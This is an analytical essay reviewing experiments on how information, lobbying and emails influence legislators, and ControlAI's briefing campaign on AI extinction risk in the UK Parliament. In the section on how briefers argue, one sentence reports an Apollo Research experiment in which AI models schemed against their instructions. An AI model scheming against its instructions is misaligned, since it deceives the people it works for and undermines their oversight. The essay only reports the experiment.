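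The briefings described a serious drafting error in one bill. Members who heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had fixed the error before the vote. Zelizer warns against relying much on a single bill chosen after the fact, and the cosponsorship result could well be due to chance. If the pattern is real, members were responding to what they had learned, since attention alone would have raised support even for a bad bill.

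The briefings had most effect on members who already tended to support the bill's sponsor, which Zelizer measured by how often they had cosponsored that sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average record, those briefed were about twice as likely to cosponsor the bill (10.7% against 5.1%), while the briefing made little difference among members who rarely cosponsored that sponsor's bills. This matches the prediction that information passes most easily between like-minded people. Information can therefore also widen disagreement, by winning over likely supporters but not likely opponents. The pattern was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when Zelizer measured support for the sponsor from the session before the experiment.

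A researcher who delivers the treatment in person may unintentionally influence the result, though Zelizer took the outcomes from public records. The subject was also unusually favourable, since few legislators want to oppose veterans. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on an issue like Barack Obama's health-care law.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

The staffer in Zelizer's study had no client. Camp and colleagues tested whether lobbyists could get the same result in four experiments, with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, between March 2016 and March 2018. The first experiment took place in the legislature that Zelizer had studied and again used 16 veterans bills. The researchers randomly assigned some members to a staffer of the Veterans Caucus, some to an outside advocate and the rest to neither. The staffer and the advocate gave legislators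 the same information face to face. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on a public-access television show.

| First experiment | Control | Advocate | Staffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bills cosponsored | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Raw difference from control | – | −2.8 points | +10.4 points |
| Adjusted difference (standard error) | – | −1.2 (2.1) | +4.0 (3.1) |

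The staffer's result falls from over 10 points to 4 when adjusted for differences between bills. Two of the 16 bills were popular with everyone, and by chance the staffer had a disproportionate share of the briefings on them. Members would often have cosponsored those two bills without a briefing. The adjusted estimate is the better figure because it compares members' responses to the same bill.

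This experiment is too imprecise to support Camp and colleagues' conclusion that the information worked when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the advocate. The staffer's estimated effect has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The gap of about 5 points between the staffer's effect and the advocate's could also be due to chance. The main evidence that information from a staffer works is Zelizer's earlier experiment, which found an effect of similar size with more data. The advocate's result is more informative on its own, because it makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely.

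The other three experiments took place in a full-time north-eastern legislature. In two of them, the in-house lobbyist for a private college asked more than 200 members to tweet support for two items in the state budget: aid for graduate students and building grants for private colleges. Each member also received a research sheet on only one of the items, chosen at random. The sheet on building grants said that the programme had funded only half of the previous year's applications and claimed that it had helped create 10,000 jobs.

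The sheets did not increase the number of members who tweeted support. In 2016, about six members tweeted support for the item they had no sheet on, and three for the item they did. In 2017, when the lobbyist sent the sheet by post as well as email, about seven tweeted support for the item without a sheet and five for the item with one. Repeating the message in the second year made no difference either. In the fourth experiment, the president of a trade association for colleges wrote to half of 196 members about student aid, but nobody in either half tweeted about it.

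Some of these messages may have gone unread, although several offices replied and one member wrote, "I am on board". Tweets are also a poor measure when hardly anyone sends them. A lobbyist's success in getting a clause into a bill or arranging a vote would not show up in these figures. But the face-to-face experiment does not have these weaknesses, and it also found no effect from the advocate.

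The experiments also excluded some of the people lobbyists care about most. In the second, the college's lobbyist would not let a random draw decide whether party leaders got the information, so the researchers excluded the leaders. The fourth excluded leaders and members with key committee posts. The results therefore describe ordinary members late in the process, when the content of the bills was largely settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when the agenda is set and bills are drafted.

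### Telephone calls and restaurant meals

Another experiment, by Yan (2020), tested whether telephone calls made state legislators more likely to support an interest group's bill. According to the summary by Camp and colleagues, a call from the group's employee did not increase support, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

Lobbyists do better when they meet in restaurants than in legislators' offices, according to *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with a lobbying firm in California and randomly divided the whole state legislature into three groups. The firm's lobbyist asked to meet one group in their offices and another in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked legislators or their staff to support the same state policy and say so on social media.

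*When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports that legislators lobbied in a restaurant supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those lobbied in their offices or not contacted. Camp and colleagues put the effect of the same experiment at 12 points. The smaller figure may include everyone the lobbyist was assigned to meet, and the larger one only those who came. Either effect would be much bigger than the one Zelizer found.

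Because the request was the same in both places, information cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people are in a better mood and less distracted away from the office, and that asking someone to leave the office for a meeting signals that the request is important. A legislator who has just enjoyed a meal with someone may also find it awkward to refuse a small favour, so the meal may have worked partly as an exchange. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. Restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose ideology was far from the interest group's, and Zelizer's briefings were similarly limited.

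Lobbying in social settings such as restaurants is common. The same researchers surveyed lobbyists in ten states, and 90% of the 316 who answered had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting. One of the four researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm and so has an interest in showing that lobbying works, though this does not invalidate a random draw.

### Mayors, councillors and research findings

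The largest effect on policy comes from an experiment in Brazil, which Hjort and colleagues ran with 1,818 mayors at a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research into letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented trials from several countries, including one in Peru where a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%. The mayors left with a short written summary.

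Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32% of those in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), which is on the edge of statistical significance. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised the use of reminders by roughly 4 points, which is the more useful number for anyone planning to brief a whole legislature.

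Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, so the mayors were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. The session had no effect on the use of financial incentives for paying tax, the only other tax policy the interviewers asked about. This is some evidence that the session did more than draw the mayors' attention to taxes. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation without any research might have worked equally well.

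Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they were cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. The letters also bring in money, which mayors wanted. A mayor can order them, whereas a legislator convinced by a briefing still has to win over a majority.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would help children in their municipality, then showed many of them the result of a study. On average, these officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's. They did not give more weight to results that fitted their existing opinion. About a quarter did not change their estimate, even though almost all the officials had been willing to pay something to see a result.

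The experiment by Bergan and colleagues used more divisive policies. They asked 232 elected local officials across the United States about focused deterrence (a policing strategy), stand-your-ground laws on self-defence, cash assistance and rent control. Each official saw either strong evidence (several large studies) or weak evidence (an anecdote or one small study) on two of the four. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly changed it.

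A change of one point out of seven is substantial on subjects as partisan as rent control. But the officials recorded it in an online survey moments after reading the evidence, when changing their minds had no consequences for them. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a month later or acted on it.

### What the experiments asked legislators to do

| Study | Who gave the information | What they wanted | Effect |
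|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Caucus staffer | Cosponsor veterans bills (no explicit request) | About +5 points |
| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | Advocate or caucus staffer | Cosponsor veterans bills | None for the advocate; +4 for the staffer, possibly chance |
| Camp and colleagues, other three | Lobbyists for colleges | Tweet support for college funding | None |
| Yan | Interest-group employee, by telephone | Support the group's bill | None |
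| Grose and colleagues | Lobbyist, in an office or restaurant | Post support for a state policy | None in offices; +12 or +25 in restaurants |
| Hjort and colleagues | Researchers and a mayors' association | Send tax reminders | +10 points among those who attended |
| Bergan and colleagues | Researchers | Rate policies in a survey | About +1 on a seven-point scale |

Camp and colleagues do not describe the bill in Yan's experiment, but the other experiments mostly asked legislators for something that would offend few people or commit them to nothing. Business groups opposed one of the veterans bills, which would have encouraged employers to give veterans a paid day off on Veterans Day, but one bill in 16 is too few to analyse separately. None of these experiments concerned AI. A separate email experiment on AI policy measured whether state legislators engaged with the message, which requires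 even less of them than posting a tweet.

A law that restricts frontier developers would impose costs on some of the richest companies in the world, and those companies would send their own experts to dispute the briefing. In the earlier arithmetic, one neutral briefing raises a legislator's belief that a bill is needed to 33%. That would be enough if the bill were harmless, since the legislator might cosponsor it on a 30% chance that it was needed. But the same legislator might want to be 60% sure before angering donors, employers and party leaders, in which case the briefing would change their belief by just as much without visibly changing what they do. Two independent neutral advisers who agreed would raise the belief to 69% and could change the decision.

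Information may also matter more on AI than on other costly subjects. Many of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed felt they knew too little about AI to make decisions on it. Zelizer's briefings worked in a legislature where nobody else was supplying information about veterans bills, and a part-time state legislature with no AI specialists may be in a similar position. By 2026, though, members of Congress had heard from companies, campaigns and researchers for several years, so another briefing there would probably add less.

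The experiments suggest that an AI campaign would do better to get its evidence to legislators through their own nonpartisan staff than to present it itself, though only one small study compares the two messengers directly. The experiments provide much less guidance on how to influence the people who control the agenda. Congressional leaders decided whether the AI bills of 2026 reached the floor, and the college's lobbyist would not let leaders be assigned at random.

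## Which messages about AI get legislators' attention?

The legislators Zelizer studied had agreed to a briefing before they heard anything about the bills. Most people who want to talk to a legislator about AI have to start with an email, which the office may never open. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested what such an email should contain. It appears to be the only field experiment to test messages about AI on legislators.

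### Stories and fact sheets by email

In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff, together with a non-partisan AI think tank, emailed all of the about 7,300 state legislators in the United States to invite them to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff had preregistered the study, putting their plans on record beforehand, which made it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

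Each legislator received one of six versions of the email, chosen at random. Two versions told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One email in each pair stressed economic and international competition, and the other stressed social and ethical effects. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

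The researchers measured engagement by clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the emails that only described the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, among both Democrats and Republicans. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that stories did so well on a technical subject, since many government programmes assume that policymakers lack expertise.

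The comparison emails linked to an organisation's website, which is less inviting than a fact sheet on a subject the office may soon have to deal with. Part of the gain may therefore have come from offering something specific to read, whether a story or expert information, which would also explain why the two did about equally well.

The Chilean officials in Cruz's study were also swayed by a story but were no more likely to choose one to read. Stories may influence what legislators conclude more than what they decide to read. The evidence from other subjects is mixed, though. In two email trials on substance use, legislators' offices clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender included a personal story, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*.

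### How many offices is 34%?

A 34% gain could mean a handful of extra offices or several hundred, depending on how many would have responded anyway. Schiff and Schiff's abstract and their later article about the experiment give only relative gains, so we cannot calculate the absolute gains. The table shows what they would be at three assumed rates of engagement.

| Assumed engagement in the comparison group | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000 emails |
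|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 6 or 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 14 or 17 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 56 or 68 |

Even at the highest of these rates, nearly three-quarters of offices would have ignored the more successful email. The true rate was probably higher than 2%. If each version went to the same number of legislators, about 2,400 received each kind of email, and a gain of 28% would be hard to tell from chance unless at least 4% or 5% of the comparison group had engaged.

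Under the same assumption, the gap between 28% and 34% could easily be due to chance for every rate in the table. The experiment is good evidence that stories and facts both work better than an introduction to the sender, but it gives campaigners no reason to prefer stories.

### Where the emails worked best

Legislators in more professionalised legislatures engaged more with both stories and expert information. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. A well-staffed office has someone to read unsolicited emails and attend webinars. Schiff and Schiff point out that this creates a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

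Email may be a poor way to reach part-time legislators. All the legislators Zelizer approached in person agreed to a briefing, but Zelizer was working for a caucus of their colleagues, and an outside group could not count on the same response.

Legislators also engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI. They may have had more to learn or, like the legislators Zelizer studied, fewer offers of help. But the researchers could randomise only the emails, and states with professionalised legislatures or early AI laws differ from the rest in size, wealth and industry. Any of those differences could explain part of the pattern.

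### What a click measures

A click shows that somebody in the office thought a link was worth opening. That person is often a staff member, and the legislator may never hear about it. A legislator who opposes AI regulation may open a fact sheet to rebut it, while one who already supports regulation may not need to open it. Attending a webinar takes more effort than clicking, but people also attend events to find out what the other side is saying.

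Schiff and Schiff tested whether messages got legislators' attention, which is the first step towards legislation. They did not measure whether legislators came to believe that AI was dangerous or supported a bill about it. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies, so an email that gets more clicks could still reduce support for a bill.

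Clicks have one advantage over the survey answers collected by Cruz and by Bergan and colleagues. Legislators and staff clicked during an ordinary working day, when the email had to compete with everything else in their inboxes.

### After ChatGPT

The experiment took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. States considered just over 150 pieces of AI legislation between 2019 and 2022 (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). An email about AI was unusual then, and many recipients had probably never had to take a position on the subject.

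State legislators now have many other sources of information. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported that Democrats from around the country were sharing bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Members of that group have less need for a think tank's fact sheet. In Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026), Kansas legislators said they used chatbots for quick background on unfamiliar issues. Unlike an unsolicited email, a chatbot answers when the legislator has a question.

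Schiff and Schiff's results imply that engagement should have fallen as more states passed AI laws. On the other hand, legislators may open more emails about AI now that voters and donors care about it. No published study appears to have repeated the email experiment, so we don't know which effect is stronger. Hatz and colleagues found that local officials' support for regulation rose within a single year, so older results on this subject can quickly become outdated.

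The competitive message has changed too. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the race with China was a favourite theme of both parties, but legislators used it to justify very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said that the United States was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power stations. A campaign for safety rules that opens with China may get Barr's attention but lead to a discussion of electricity instead of safety.

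### Does Congress follow the public's lead?

Legislators also come across ideas about AI that nobody has sent them. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether members of Congress talk about AI after the public does, and whether it matters which aspect of AI the public is discussing. This is the AI study that Signé's review summarises.

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff then used keyword lists to sort them by subject: innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, or competition with other countries. A tweet could count under more than one subject.

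Schiff then counted each week's messages and used two statistical methods. The first tests whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, after allowing for the trend in each series and for the tendency of one busy week to follow another. The second uses the previous two weeks of public tweets, congressional tweets and news articles to predict the next week's counts. If last week's public tweets improve the prediction of this week's congressional tweets, the public counts as leading Congress.

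The table gives the results of the first method. Each row shows how congressional tweets changed when public tweets on the same subject rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation.

| Subject | Baseline congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
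| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The *p*-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The percentages may be somewhat too high. The paper's 1,477 congressional tweets over three years average more than nine a week, and against that baseline the first increase would be about 16%.

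The second method gave similar results. Earlier public tweets accounted for 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. Schiff contrasts this with a 2019 study by Barberá and colleagues, which covered 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

The contrast between economics and ethics is weaker than it looks. The ethics result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but its estimate of 13% is not far below the 20% for innovation. The *p*-values imply a standard error of 8 or 9 points for each figure, so the 7-point gap could easily be chance. Schiff allows that the public might have some influence on ethics. The data are good evidence that the public's economic tweets and Congress's moved together, but they do little to rule out the same link for ethical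 tweets.

Over the period, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Something other than a general rise in public tweeting must explain most of the growth in Congress. Schiff mentions academics and civil-society groups as a smaller public that cares about AI ethics, though the study did not track them separately. If they were responsible, a small number of specialists got Congress to pay attention to a risk that few other people were discussing, which is what campaigners on catastrophic risk hope to do.

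### What the timing of tweets can show

The first method compares tweets within the same week, so it cannot establish who tweeted first. The second uses the order of events, but one group tweeting before another doesn't show that it influenced the other. If a company unveils a new product on a Friday, for example, enthusiasts might tweet about it within hours and congressional offices the following week. The public would then appear to lead Congress even if no member had read a public tweet.

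Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of causation and notes that the models leave out elections and focusing events. But Schiff argues that a hidden common cause is less likely where influence seems to run in only one direction. The product launch is a counterexample, because news that reaches one group sooner than another produces the same one-way pattern. The email experiment avoids this problem because random assignment determined which legislators received a story.

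People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are not a cross-section of voters either. Schiff thinks they are probably more interested in innovation than specialists who worry about ethics are. State legislators may also respond to different things than members of Congress do. *Bottom Up?*, an analysis of 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators followed national debates but also paid attention to local concerns and regional media.

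The two studies' findings on ethical messages are compatible. State legislators opened an organisation's emails about ethics as readily as its emails about economics, but that doesn't mean Congress would respond to tweets about ethics from strangers. An organisation with limited money would probably do better to write to legislators than to try to get the public to tweet, although no experiment has compared the two.

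### Messages about catastrophe

Neither study dealt with loss of control or human extinction. No published experiment appears to have tested messages about catastrophic AI risk on legislators or their staff. *Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance*, a conference paper from April 2026, is the closest recent work, but it concerns policies. It uses a conjoint experiment on legislative experts and citizens in South Korea, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them. This method can show what kind of AI rules legislative experts prefer, but not what would make them read about AI.

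Extinction was the weakest theme in two message tests on the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes one with 1,063 respondents, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes another with 3,467 British adults. Legislators might react differently, because dealing with national dangers is part of their job. They might also be more wary than the public of a subject that could make them look foolish.

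ControlAI reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it had to refine its explanation of the risk repeatedly before it won its first supporters in the British Parliament. The better explanation may have contributed to its later success, but AI was also improving and in the news, and parliamentarians could by then see that colleagues had signed up. Only a randomised comparison of two explanations over the same months could separate these causes.

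National legislatures have too few members for such a test to detect small differences reliably. Suppose a campaign emailed half of the 535 members of Congress about extinction and the other half about cyberattacks, and 5% of the second group replied. About 12% of the first group would have to reply for the campaign to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the campaign emailed all 7,300 state legislators instead, a 6.5% reply rate to the extinction email would be enough. A test in Congress would need to measure a more common response, such as agreeing to a meeting. Alternatively, the campaign could write to the same members about several subjects over time, much as Zelizer briefed each member on several bills.

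## What do private briefings and signed statements achieve?

In December 2024 ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians it had never met and offering to explain how AI could cause human extinction. It privately briefed those who accepted, then asked them to sign a public statement. About three advisers did this work, and by May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatures. The campaign is well documented, but it was not an experiment, and nearly all of its figures come from ControlAI or people linked to it.

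### From a cold email to a signature

lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI, describe the campaign as a funnel. It runs from the first contact to a briefing, a signature, a public statement by the member and finally action in Parliament, such as a debate or an amendment.

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and writing to everyone else worked better than expected. García Martínez kept following up after one or two unanswered messages, because silence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Whether parliamentarians replied often depended on which email was at the top of their inbox that day. At the end of a 45-minute meeting, García Martínez tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

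The four-sentence statement begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine and adds, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Finally, it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

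A member can sign the statement without expecting extinction, since the opening sentence only records what other people have said. The claim about security is stronger. The request is mild for a Labour member, who is asking a Labour government to do what it promised. ControlAI itself wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement does not mention a ban.

### How the briefers argue

García Martínez opens by handing over the list of people who signed a one-sentence warning about AI in 2023, because a stranger from a campaign has little authority to claim on their own that AI could kill everyone. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some parliamentarians are startled that the people building the technology signed it. If one objects that chief executives are advertising their products, García Martínez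 replies that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

Briefers then present signs that voters care. In a survey ControlAI worked on with the polling company YouGov, 79% of respondents supported a UK regulator for AI and 87% wanted developers to prove that systems were safe before release. Briefers also bring newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. The polls and articles show a member that signing is unlikely to cause trouble with constituents, but they are not evidence that the danger is real.

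The briefers also compare AI with other dangerous industries. They argue that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety, just as engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load and drug companies have to complete trials before they sell a medicine. Parliamentarians usually follow this argument easily. Its weak point is that nobody has an agreed test for an AI system more capable than its examiners, whereas engineers know how to test a bridge. A duty to prove safety might therefore amount to a ban. ControlAI wants that, but it is more than many supporters of drug regulation would expect.

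Technical evidence plays a smaller part. García Martínez recommends a two-minute video of an experiment by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which AI models schemed against their instructions. Briefers also use short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built", because parliamentarians who cannot repeat an argument in their own words will not defend it in public. Mostly, though, briefers ask parliamentarians to trust named experts. Relying on experts is reasonable for parliamentarians with three or four busy staff, but it makes a signature weak evidence that the signatory has examined the case.

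### The numbers so far

| Date | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | 1 in 3 of the 70 or more parliamentarians briefed had signed (about 24 people) |
| 9 December 2025 | More than 100 signatories |
| March 2026 | More than 110 signatories |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 signatories; 48.5% of those briefed had signed |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 supporters |

The December figure comes from *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025), the March figure from ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), and the July figure from *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Of the 125 signatories in May, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

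The 48.5% rate excludes members who supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by then. If each was with one unconvinced member, the meetings produced about 78 signatures, and some 47 people signed without a briefing. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. The rest of the 47 may have followed colleagues or already agreed.

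On the same assumption, the share of members who signed rose from about 34% (24 of the first 70) to about 60% (54 of the next 90). The true rise may be smaller, because some of the first group may have signed after May 2025.

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months, according to lgonza and the co-author. In the United States, the equivalent of just over one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress (about 3%) and staff in more than 90 offices in a similar period, so most of this work has reached staff. ControlAI now reports over 100 briefings of members and staff there, and says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. The American campaign openly asks for a worldwide prohibition, and it reports briefings and messages instead of signatures.

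### Two debates in the House of Lords

ControlAI says that its coalition led to two debates in the House of Lords, and two took place in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, and closed by asking ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence, and began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament).

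Lord Hunt's thanks are good evidence that the campaign helped with that debate. Its part in the earlier one is less clear. Lord Fairfax's question, printed in the House of Lords Library briefing, cited a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. Other campaigns were also active. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a separate group, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

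Both Lords debates were short debates on a question to the government, a format that ends without a vote. They put the subject on the record and required a minister to reply. Three days before the second debate, a minister told Lord Hunt that experts still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

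### The shutdown amendment

On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who has signed the statement, and a cross-party group tabled an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. ControlAI helped write the amendment, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru cosponsored it.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of the clause. It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems running in it, in an emergency. An emergency was defined as a case where an important network was compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power. The government would have had to report every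 six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June. Melanie Ward, a Scottish Labour MP, said ministers needed to be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Luke Myer, another Labour MP, backed last-resort powers over data centres. Myer's speech began with a 2020 cyberattack that cut off online services for about 135,000 residents of Redcar and Cleveland. Unlike the statement, the amendment let MPs discuss AI through a harm their constituents had already suffered.

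Sobel's clause never came to a vote. MPs voted on three other amendments that day, rejected all of them and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The government had a large majority, so the clause would probably have failed, but a vote would have shown which signatories were willing to oppose their own party on the subject. Without a vote, the list of cosponsors is the best available measure. Even if all eleven had signed the statement, about three-quarters of the MPs who signed it did not put their names to the amendment.

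### From regulation to a ban

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI had drafted it, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the day before. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

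The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons set its second reading for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Members often introduce such bills to draw attention to a subject.

The letter is the best sign that early signatures led to more demanding commitments. In May, 93 members of the two Westminster houses had signed a statement calling for regulation, and four months later more than 70 signed a letter calling for a ban. At least one, the Labour MP John McDonnell, signed the statement, cosponsored the amendment and signed the letter. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of the statement's Westminster signatories would have gone from supporting regulation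 to supporting a ban. Nobody appears to have published the overlap, and many of the letter's signatories may be new supporters.

There also appears to be no public record of signatories withdrawing or later acting against the statement. They have had few chances to act against it, since neither the two Lords debates nor the amendment came to a vote. A signatory who became a minister would face a harder test, because ministers have to defend the government's position in public.

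### Hearings in Canada

Andrea Miotti credits the campaign with a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included Miotti, two colleagues from ControlAI, and people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also warn about extinction. The invitations gave campaigners access to decision-makers. The hearings do not show that committee members agreed with the witnesses, and the claim that the briefings led to the hearings comes from ControlAI itself.

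### How a signature can matter without changing a belief

Suppose the briefings convinced nobody, and everyone who signed already had some concern about AI. The signatures might still change what happens next.

One reason is consistency. Psychologists have found that people who agree to a small request become somewhat more likely to agree to a larger one on the same subject, perhaps because they start to see themselves as supporters of the cause. A parliamentarian who has signed a statement may therefore be more willing to cosponsor an amendment. But they might also feel that signing was enough, just as Weber's farmers stopped worrying after taking one protective step.

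Signing also lets constituents, journalists and rival candidates hold a member to account, for example by asking why someone who called superintelligence a security threat did nothing about it. This works only if somebody is watching and the promise is specific enough to break. The ControlAI statement names no bill, so a signatory could have voted against the shutdown clause and still claimed to support binding regulation in some other form. A member who signed the letter backing Sobel's bill would find it much harder to justify voting against that bill.

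Signatures may have their greatest effect on colleagues who have not signed. A member who is privately worried about extinction may stay silent because nobody else mentions it and the subject sounds like science fiction. If forty others feel the same way, all of them can stay silent for years. A public list ends this by showing each of them that others are worried too. Replying to a reader, Miotti described the aim as building "common knowledge", so that people know that others know about the risk.

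The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person in such a group. Suppose that one of ten members will sign regardless of what the others do, a second will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first signature leads to the second, the second to the third, and so on until all ten have signed.

Without the member who needed one colleague to go first, the first member still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so nobody follows. The total falls from ten signatures to one, although the nine remaining members have not changed their opinions.

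| Group | Members who sign |
|---|---|
| All ten members | 10 |
| Without the member who needs one other signature | 1 |
| Without that member, but with one signature from outside the group | 9 |

The last row shows why a campaign might spend a lot of effort on a former minister or a respected peer. With that person's name already on the list, the first member's signature makes two, so the member who was waiting for two signs, and the rest follow. Briefing the member who needs two signatures and persuading them to accept one would do much less good, because that member would sign but the next would still be waiting for a third name.

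In this example, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many members agree. Most of the people on a long list may have been waiting for others to sign first, and many members who agree may be missing from a very short one.

Some of ControlAI's figures fit this account. Members it met later, who could see more names on the list, were more likely to sign, though the better pitch and the news about AI may also explain that. But signing would speed up in a cascade, and it slowed from about 11 signatures a month between May and December 2025 to about five a month over the next five months. The campaign may have run out of members who were easy to reach, or its staff may have moved on to the amendment and other countries. The dates of individual signatures would be more informative, because in a cascade members should sign soon after colleagues they know well.

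### What the briefings can take credit for

ControlAI's contact with members clearly produced signatures, because members could not have signed a statement they had never seen. It is much harder to tell whether the briefings changed anyone's view. The UK's national and devolved legislatures have roughly 1,700 members. ControlAI says it contacted all of them, and it held about 160 meetings, so at most about one in ten accepted a meeting.

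Legislators who accept a briefing are likely to be more sympathetic than those who don't. Suppose 80 of the 1,700 legislators would have signed any reasonable statement about AI risk, and all 80 accepted a meeting, along with 80 curious colleagues who were never going to sign. Half of those briefed would then have signed without anyone changing their mind. This example requires only about 5% of legislators to have been that sympathetic at the start, which is plausible.

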